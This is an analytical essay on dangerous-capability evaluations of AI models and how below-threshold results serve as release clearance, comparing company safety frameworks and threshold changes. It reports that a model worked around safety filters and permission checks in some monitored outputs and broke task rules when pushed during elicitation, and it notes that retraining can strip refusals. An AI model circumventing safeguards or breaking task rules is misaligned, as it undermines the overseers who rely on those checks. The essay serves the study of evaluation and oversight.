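# When passing a dangerous-capability test is treated as permission to build and release AI faster

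## How a test for dangerous capabilities comes to decide a release

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a person make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before releasing a new one, and government institutes and independent organisations run some too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says that companies and governments partly rely on such tests for highly consequential release decisions.

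A developer usually sets a threshold in advance, which is the level of a dangerous capability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. If testing finds that the model has not reached that level, the finding is called a below-threshold result. The result becomes a clearance when the developer treats it as permission to release the model or continue training it. The tests are often intended for this purpose. But a test may have missed the capability, or the developer may have moved the threshold, and a pass may then make people less cautious than they would have been without a test.

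### What the test measures

Testers cannot let terrorists try a model to find out whether it would help them, so they use substitute tasks. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how testers name an unacceptable outcome, list the ways a user or the model itself might cause it, and design "proxy tasks", safe exercises that a model should be able to do if it could do the dangerous ones. The paper's example for a model that might support itself on the internet and accumulate resources is setting up an account, without human help, on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

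In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a harmless proxy task. Given the specification of an unusual new programming language, the model had to write a compiler for it, which is a program that turns code into something a computer can run. Anthropic set the threshold at 90% of the harder test cases, a level it estimated at 40 hours of human work. The model passed 93.7% of the basic cases and 69.37% of the harder ones, so it fell below the threshold.

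The compiler task matters here because it belongs to a set about AI research. A model that could do such research alone might speed up AI progress until Anthropic's ways of assessing risk stopped working. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The task has its own threshold, a number, but that number is only evidence about the ability, and someone has to judge how good that evidence is.

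Opus 4.5 exceeded the threshold on most of the other tasks in the set. It made one piece of code 252 times faster, against a threshold of 100 times. On a second set of research tasks, it scored 0.604 against a threshold of 0.6. Anthropic called the first set saturated or close to it, meaning that models now score too high for the test to show that they are below the capability threshold. It still judged the model to be below that threshold, partly based on the opinions of its own technical staff, which were sensible to ask for but are a different kind of evidence from a test score. None of the 18 staff it asked believed the model could fully automate a junior role.

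A threshold also depends on who is using the model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, Carter Musheno writes that AI may bring a state laboratory, which already has most of what it needs, to the threshold while leaving a novice far below it. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing the multi-stage work itself. A developer that ran only one of these studies could have misjudged what the other would find.

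What a model can do, what it tends to do and what its safeguards let through are also three separate things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Both have the same abilities, but Fable, which anyone can use, has extra filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, which is for vetted users, has looser ones. As for what the model tends to do, Anthropic caught it doing things such as working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the internal outputs it monitored.

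A dangerous-capability evaluation measures only what a model is able to do, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse. Otherwise, the model might refuse a task it could do, and the developer could wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability.

Even a willing model may not show everything it can do. Testers try to draw out its full abilities through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training, a process called elicitation. Anthropic's testers gave Opus 4.5 tools and rewrote their prompts after studying where it failed. If testers draw out less than a determined user could (under-elicitation), a model that is above the threshold may score below it, which is a false negative. Elicitation can also inflate scores. Anthropic dropped two variants of its code-speeding task after finding that constantly urging the model to do better often led it to break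 the task's rules.

The natural standard for elicitation is to draw out whatever capabilities an attacker could, but developers do not always try to meet it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to use prompting, tools and further training to "avoid underestimating model capabilities", but scores it at 50% on this point because the developer never connects those methods to what real attackers might do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, and argues that wider access would reduce false negatives.

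Ruling out a capability is therefore a much stronger claim than reporting a low score, because it means the evidence is strong enough to exclude the capability, not just that testers failed to find it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, states that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

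### The if-then idea

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which the non-profit evaluator published in September 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals, is an early and influential account of how test results should govern development. Under such a policy, a developer states which dangerous capabilities its present protections could not handle and tests for early signs of them. If they appear, the developer improves its protections, and if it cannot do so quickly, it stops making the model more capable until it has improved them. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check that the developer was keeping its promises.

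One of its examples was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols for biological weapons. The developer would need security good enough to prevent theft of the model, and controls that reliably kept users from getting that help. It could not deploy the model, even inside the company, until the controls were in place. If its security fell short, it would have to protect the model as well as it could and hold off building similar ones.

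Policies of this type, usually called safety frameworks, are now common. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks link capability thresholds to safeguards, but they differ considerably in where they set the thresholds and in who has to prove what.

The rule "if the model is dangerous, stop" does not imply "if the test found no danger, go" unless the test would have found the danger. METR stated this assumption openly. It expected development to halt where dangerous capabilities appeared and to continue where they had not, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" It added that the science was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early warning signs without constant false alarms.

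### Arguing that the model cannot do it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues sort these arguments into four kinds, using the example of a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is in jail (control), because the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), because the head of a security firm vouches for it (deference), or because the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability). The inability argument for an AI model is that it is safe because it could not do the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed.

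A below-threshold result feeds this argument directly, but it does not complete it. Several other things have to hold:

- Failing the proxy task really does imply failing at the harm.
- The model still fails after further training on human demonstrations of the task, and that training reliably brings out whatever ability is there.
- The model stays incapable for as long as it is in use, whatever it learns and however people modify it.
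- The testers are roughly as good as real attackers at thinking of ways to cause harm.

The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. Users build software around a model, known as scaffolding, that lets it plan, use tools and check its own work, and testers are unlikely to find the best version before release. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask for a margin of safety. Testers should also try easier versions of the dangerous task and measure how far the model is from doing the real one, so that a better prompt or better scaffolding would not later close that gap. Opus 4.5 had a margin of about 20 points on the compiler task and none on the second set of research tasks. The margin matters even more for a model that anyone can download, since the developer cannot withdraw it.

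Clymer and colleagues rate the inability argument, that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm, as strong when the model falls well short of the danger threshold. They also expected the argument to stop working as models improved, because a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. This has begun to happen. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it now relies on safeguards such as filters for that danger. It still uses the inability argument for novel weapons, because it judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace rare experts. A single release can therefore depend on a below-threshold test result for one danger and on safeguards for another.

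### From a low score to a faster race

The claim that passing a test makes AI development more dangerous is a chain of five links, and different evidence bears on each.

1. A test gives a low result. What matters most is how often that result is a false negative. Experiments that retest models with better elicitation bear on this, as do the statistics of what a run of failures can exclude and incidents with models that had already passed.
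2. The people deciding believe the result. Published release decisions and outside reviews show how much weight it carried. Sometimes it carried little: METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgement of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the relevant tests were saturated.
3. The developer treats the result as permission. Written policies show what a pass allows on paper, and release decisions show what it allowed in practice.
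4. Work then goes faster than it otherwise would. This would be a case of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer, or because people believe it has. Release records help a little, and so does any case where a test slowed a developer down.
5. Rivals respond, by racing (developing at full speed) where they might have kept to pacing (holding development to the speed at which safety advances). The evidence comes from mathematical models, from experiments with people, and from the record of shared evaluations, the tests or thresholds that several rivals accept as valid.

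Each link needs its own evidence. Proof that tests miss half of what models can do, for example, would not show whether any developer had sped up as a result. The link about speed looks weakest because it requires comparing what a company did with what it would have done with the same model but no test result to cite, which nobody observed.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to catastrophe, points out that other priorities may override even accurate test results. If that happens routinely, a pass does not serve as permission, because the model would have been released anyway. The claim that it does would then be false, but the reason is worrying, since a failed test would not stop a release either.

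Even an accurate pass might cause harm, by bringing the next model forward to a date before its safeguards are ready. Competition makes this plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Shared tests could reduce the risk or add to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* lists carefully defined thresholds among the things that rivals may have an interest in sharing, but if they all rely on the same test, any danger it misses would get past all of them.

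### The case for taking a pass at face value

On the rival reading, a below-threshold result rightly permits release, and the test is valuable because it stops some other releases. METR had something close to this in mind in 2023, when it hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. A test that never permitted a release would have been no use to the second group. Clearing models for release does allow faster development than a blanket pause would, but compared with having no policy at all, a test seems able only to slow a developer down or leave its pace unchanged.

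*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as a case where a threshold worked. The model completed a long simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, OpenAI classified it as "High" under criteria it had set beforehand, and safeguards and a restricted-access programme followed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the same exercise in six of ten attempts that month, but no protocol in Anthropic's policy came into force because the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

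The two readings differ on what would happen without the test. Under the rival reading, the developer would release the model anyway, perhaps sooner, whereas under the claim it would release the model later or with more protection, because nobody could vouch for it. Events in 2025 give some support to both. Several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and they released them with additional safeguards. The tests worked as intended in those cases. But the developers added the safeguards because the models had not clearly passed, and after a false negative they would presumably have released them without those safeguards.

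## Written company policies: what a pass permits and how thresholds have changed

A developer that releases a dangerous model after a test misses the danger may still be keeping all its commitments. Its safety framework determines what it must still do after a below-threshold result, which is usually not much. Developers revise these frameworks often, sometimes within weeks of a model coming close to a threshold, so the revision history is at least as informative as the current wording.

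### What each framework permits

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tracks three kinds of capability in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. Neither requirement applies to a model below High. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

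In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which dealt with extreme risks, and divided responsibility for cyber threats, biological risks and loss of control among other units, according to Darth Sahara's (2026) report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*. Changing who applies the rules can change how strictly the company reads a borderline result, even if every threshold stays the same.

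The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels and early-warning tests meant to alert the company before a model reaches one. This provides something like the margin of safety that Clymer and colleagues asked for. If a test triggers a warning, the company draws up a response plan, and it reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a level. Neither step is required if there is no warning.

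The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, comes closest to explicitly treating a pass as permission. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), written with the consultancy Concordia AI, sets a yellow line for early warnings and a red line for intolerable risks. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where the developer may deploy it routinely while continuing to monitor it. In the yellow zone, the developer must strengthen safeguards and control deployment. In the red zone, it should suspend deployment, development or both.

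Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Under this policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each danger, it must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, state whether it thinks a model has crossed the threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

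This requires more than a low score, so passing a test does not automatically clear a model. But Anthropic publishes the reports on a schedule and does not hold releases until the next one. A model released between reports needs its own published analysis only if Anthropic judges it "significantly more capable" than every model it has already analysed. A reassuring finding about one model can therefore cover later models that are only somewhat more capable.

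All four frameworks leave a lot to judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study that marked a developer down over elicitation, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that work. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

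Those percentages depend on which criteria the graders chose and how they weighted them, and a different panel might have given higher scores. But two of the gaps the graders found do not depend on weighting. Almost no company had quantified the risk it would tolerate, and almost none had specified a capability threshold at which it would pause development. A framework without a pause threshold can specify when a developer should add safeguards, but it sets no point at which development should stop.

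### The argument over the burden of proof

Critics were objecting to the first policies within weeks, in October 2023. Siméon Campos, in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), argued that the policies lacked basic parts of ordinary risk management, such as a definition of acceptable risk, and gave a misleadingly rosy picture. Other critics objected to where the policies put the burden of proof. A drug company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it, but under a scaling policy, they said, an AI company carries on until someone shows that its model is dangerous, and the people looking for the danger are mostly its own staff.

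Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, took nearly the opposite view in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that a scaling policy already lets work resume once the developer's safeguards are good enough for the model, whereas advocates of an immediate pause have to explain what would end it. He also thought governments could turn such commitments into law.

Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had housed ARC Evals, made a more hedged case in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He agreed that a durable, well-enforced global pause would reduce risk further than even very good policies, but thought it would be politically difficult and costly. He thought policies like Anthropic's would create urgency about safeguards, make a pause more likely if the safeguards came too late, and improve the chances of effective regulation. He would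 have had significant reservations about them if they made regulation harder.

Both sides wanted development to stop after a clear sign of danger, so the main question is what a developer should do when its tests are inconclusive. If an inconclusive result counts as a pass, the critics are right that the burden of proof is in the wrong place, but a scaling policy that treats it as a warning is much closer to what they were asking for.

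For the lower thresholds, the defenders' account has held up fairly well. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". This puts the burden of proof on the developer, at least on paper. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stronger set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). It says it applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution where it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also says the policy led it to build better classifiers, the filters that block dangerous content.

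Regulation also followed, though it is probably weaker than what Christiano had in mind. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. These rules are mostly about transparency. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that government action had been slow and that discussion of safety had yet to gain real traction at the US federal level.

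The prediction about pauses has the weakest record. OpenAI's Astra shows that a test result can slow development. But Anthropic, whose policy was Hubinger's main example, withdrew its commitment to pause before its models reached the levels where that commitment would have been hardest to keep. Inconclusive results led to precaution while precaution was manageable, but the company changed the commitment when the next set of safeguards looked too burdensome. The critics had not predicted the precaution, but the changed commitment is close to what they feared.

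### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with two lists: the safeguards Anthropic plans to put in place whatever other companies do, and the measures it thinks the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

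The lists differ most for the most dangerous models. Under the industry list, the developer of a model that could automate AI research should argue strongly that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also have controls that would stop a malicious insider, including the chief executive. Acting alone, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security, comprehensive logs of its critical development work, systematic checks on how its models behave, and published reports on the results. These are worthwhile, but a company could do all of them and still fall far short of the industry standard.

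Anthropic's central reason is a collective action problem: a careful developer that stops while others carry on with weak protections lets them set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research. Some of the older policy's requirements may also have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which found that its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that compliance would be easy, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

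Anthropic also blamed the tests. By early 2026 its models were passing most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests didn't establish that they were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and said that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

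The collective action argument is serious, and it would hold even if the tests were perfect. When crossing a threshold obliges a developer to stop, a result below the threshold matters a great deal because it allows work to continue. Once crossing no longer forces a stop, a pass permits little that the developer could not have done anyway. Oddly, the rewritten policy therefore reduces the temptation to rely on a doubtful pass, because a fail has weaker consequences.

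### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic's remaining promise to delay depends on its competitors. It applies to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor finds a clearly better safeguard that would cost no more to adopt, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

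This list leaves out the situation most people worry about, a close race against at least one careless rival, and Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with its rivals, it must publish that comparison, set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must also approve. These steps would make a decision to race more visible, and perhaps more embarrassing, but would not prevent it.

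In 2023 the argument was over whether developers must prove safety or others must prove danger. Under these clauses, Anthropic commits to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about what other companies are doing, which is information that rivals keep from one another. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether a scenario applies. Since April 2026 it has also stated that it may pause in other circumstances, and version 3.4 says it "would strongly consider" doing so, but nobody could hold the company to that statement of attitude.

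In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. This clause is better drafted than Anthropic's in one respect, because outsiders can see whether a release has happened. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

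Under these clauses, one company's false negative can lead another company to relax its requirements. Suppose a company's test misses a dangerous ability and the company releases the model with light safeguards. Once outsiders discover the ability, OpenAI's condition is met, and it may relax its own requirements even though its own tests were sound. The promise to check overall risk first should limit the damage, but the company that wants to relax its rules does the checking itself.

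None of the clauses directly limits the speed of development. If a model stays below every threshold, they don't stop the company from developing the next one twice as quickly. Anthropic seems to have noticed this gap. According to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026), the company said in a 19 October roadmap that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to help regulate that pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without needing people.

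### Which thresholds moved, and when

Developers can have good reasons to change a threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if developers could never relax a rule, they could never risk making it strict. But it is hard to tell a correction from a change made to fit a particular model. The reason for a correction should have been just as good before any model came near the threshold. Corrections should be as likely to tighten the rule as to loosen it, and the developer should be willing to report how its models do against both the old and new wording. The timing of a change can be evidence that it was made to fit a model, but not proof, because people often notice a flaw in a threshold only when they try to use it.

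The table sets out the main changes, starting with the oldest. The wording is condensed.

| Change | Old line | New line | Stated reason | Was a model close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: self-replication | Ability to copy itself and adapt without help triggers stronger safeguards | The ability triggers more testing and faster preparation | At that level, the ability does not require the stronger safeguards | Anthropic did not say in its changelog |
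| Anthropic, October 2024: testing margin | A sixfold buffer between the model and the threshold | Informal estimates of what further scaling would add | The science cannot support a precise margin | Tests in one area were not designed to show the margin |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion | One of the tracked categories | Outside the framework | Usage rules and investigations can deal with it | Some models had scored "medium", one level below High |
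| Anthropic, May 2025: theft by insiders | Security standard excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all those a state has compromised | The dangers in question do not depend on theft by a few employees | Yes: the standard first applied that month |
| Anthropic, February 2026: automated research | Doing the whole job of an entry-level researcher | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | None specific to this line in the announcement | Yes |
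| Anthropic, May 2026: novel weapons | "Significantly help" threat actors | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts | Better match to the threat of concern | Probably |
| Anthropic, July 2026: automated research | Doubling the rate of AI progress | Doubling it, with progress speeding up overall | A steady trend may not lead to runaway acceleration | Yes |

Anthropic's removal of the sixfold margin shows that the motives for changing a rule can be mixed. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of testing three days late, that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the margin. It then removed the fixed margin from the policy and extended the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six. It had respectable reasons, since teams working to a three-month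 deadline had been rushing and nobody knew how to calculate the margin properly. It also disclosed the lapses itself. But it changed the rule to fit its practice, and in doing so removed the margin of safety that makes a low score worth relying on.

#### Automated AI research

No other threshold has moved as often as the one for automating AI research and development. From October 2024, Anthropic set it at the ability to do an entry-level researcher's whole job or to accelerate progress dramatically. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult", but still placed Claude Opus 4.6 below it. METR later agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from that model automating research and development was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's Risk Report inadequate to establish this. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy came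 into force two weeks after Anthropic's statement. It dropped the entry-level researcher threshold and kept a much more distant one, a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

That sequence looks bad, but Anthropic dropped a threshold that it could barely apply any more and kept most of the work that crossing it would have required. Crossing the threshold obliged the company to identify the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and version 3.0 made this kind of assessment a regular part of its Risk Reports.

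Anthropic then had to revise the new threshold twice. In April 2026 it explained that the threshold meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. In the company's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Twice as much research effort would not necessarily achieve that.

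The July revision addressed a case in which AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose progress would have dropped from ninefold to threefold a year without AI, perhaps because chips were scarce, but AI kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been. Under the July wording, the model still has not crossed the threshold, because progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic argues that such a steady trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement. Anthropic now also considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

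This is a coherent definition of what Anthropic fears, and the reasoning would have been just as good in 2024. The problem is that the models were already close to the threshold. The August 2026 Risk Report describes the company's position on 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on METR's work, notes that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it still found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

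The estimate of 1.97 is practically equal to the threshold of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Later that month, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had activated part of its policy.

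If Anthropic moved the threshold to keep its models below it, it did not move it far enough, which suggests the change was an honest correction. Still, a company that treats 1.97 as below the threshold delays two commitments. Once a model is above the threshold, it counts as "highly capable", so Anthropic's promises about rivals begin to apply, and the company must obtain a full outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and has significant redactions.

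Outsiders can do little to settle the question. METR saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". This may well be true, and it means that competition limits how far the public can check whether a company has crossed a threshold designed to restrain competition. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

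#### Novel biological and chemical weapons

There is more reason for suspicion here. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make and use weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since May 2026, a model has had to be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. It would have to let a well-funded team do what the team could otherwise do only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

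Helping an expert team is much easier than replacing its most important member. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to the August Risk Report, Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Given the old wording, the first finding nearly amounts to a statement that the models had crossed the old threshold.

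This does not quite establish the point, because other parts of the definition became stricter. The old threshold covered only weapons with effects "far beyond" those of COVID-19, while the new one covers events comparable to it. Anthropic also fixed the baseline at a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Otherwise, each generation of models would make the next look less significant, since the team would already have had good help from earlier models. Mowshowitz considers the replacement of scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

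The change seems to have had little immediate effect on safeguards. gentic.news, an AI news site, reports that Anthropic judged its Mythos 5 model below the threshold for novel weapons but applied safeguards against that danger anyway. The site argues that ability is so hard to measure near a threshold that companies will tend to find it "not crossed". It suggests intermediate warning levels, at which uncertainty would count in favour of caution. These would improve on the present arrangement, in which Anthropic can acknowledge significant uplift and still report a pass. Meanwhile, The Next Web notes that Anthropic has loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models this year.

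### Where conduct departs from the text

The Mythos 5 decision was stricter than the policy required, but a company can also fall well short of its policy. When Anthropic published version 3.0 in February 2026, it promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Those classifiers, introduced in May 2025, had never run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges before Anthropic fixed the problem in April 2026.

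Anthropic later searched those exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. It also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. Readers of the policy could not have discovered the gap, and apparently nobody who wrote the first Risk Report knew to look for it. A developer can therefore meet its threshold, announce the right safeguards and still lack them in practice.

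A reader of the policy also cannot tell how a developer will treat an inconvenient result. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its competitors to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it is technically below it. On this view, the companies' judgement matters far more than their rules. Mowshowitz thinks they have so far judged well what to release and when. He would still like companies to honour thresholds they have come to think are mistaken, even when this does them some real harm, because people hurrying towards a release are good at finding reasons why a result should not count.

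## Experiments on how much capability a test misses

A developer that wants to release a model has little reason to question a low score, but the score may be low because the testers did too little to draw out the model's abilities, a process called elicitation. Researchers can check by testing the same model with weaker and then stronger elicitation. Most of these experiments use ordinary work such as mathematics and programming. A few use chemistry questions or simulated cyberattacks, which are closer to the dangers that safety frameworks cover. In the better-controlled comparisons, the gap between the two scores ranges from almost nothing to about 30 percentage points.

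### Refusals and further training

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research non-profit FAR.AI tested four models from 2024 to show how refusals can hide what a model knows. They gave the models about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could be useful for weapons, and the models hardly ever refused to answer. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

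OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. GPT-4o complied with half of the rewritten requests, but o1 complied with only 10–15%. A tester who used only the rewritten requests and counted refusals as failures would have thought o1 knew far less chemistry than GPT-4o. The drop doesn't cleanly measure what refusals hide, though, because the 39 requests were an especially alarming subset and had no answer choices.

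Testing a helpful-only version avoids this problem, but developers usually keep those versions private, and Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators had mostly tested models with their safeguards on. Sometimes a developer restricts the ability that outsiders want to measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) left out Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Testing the public version on that kind of work would have shown only what the model could do with those limits in place.

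Users who can retrain a model can also remove its refusals. Bowen and colleagues took models from Meta's Llama 3 family, which anyone can download, and trained them to comply with requests. The models then refused much less often and answered the multiple-choice chemistry questions about as accurately as before.

That training exposed knowledge without adding any, so the experiment does not show how much a model would gain from practising the dangerous task itself. Clymer and colleagues wanted testers to provide such practice, but there are few public measurements of how much it adds. This is probably the biggest gap in the evidence, particularly for downloadable models, since anybody with suitable data and enough computing power can train them this way.

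### Tools and scaffolding

Models do much better on some tasks when they can search the web or run code, but clean measurements of how much better are hard to find. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model with tools scored 27.3% on a set of time-related questions. A similar model without tools scored 3.9%, and a larger one scored 0.8%. These were different models, so the comparison shows only roughly how much the tools helped.

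In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested the same five models with three types of scaffolding. Each model attempted 139 questions from GAIA three times with each type. GAIA is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for general assistants that requires browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternated between thinking and acting. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress, and the third had the model write a full plan before it started.

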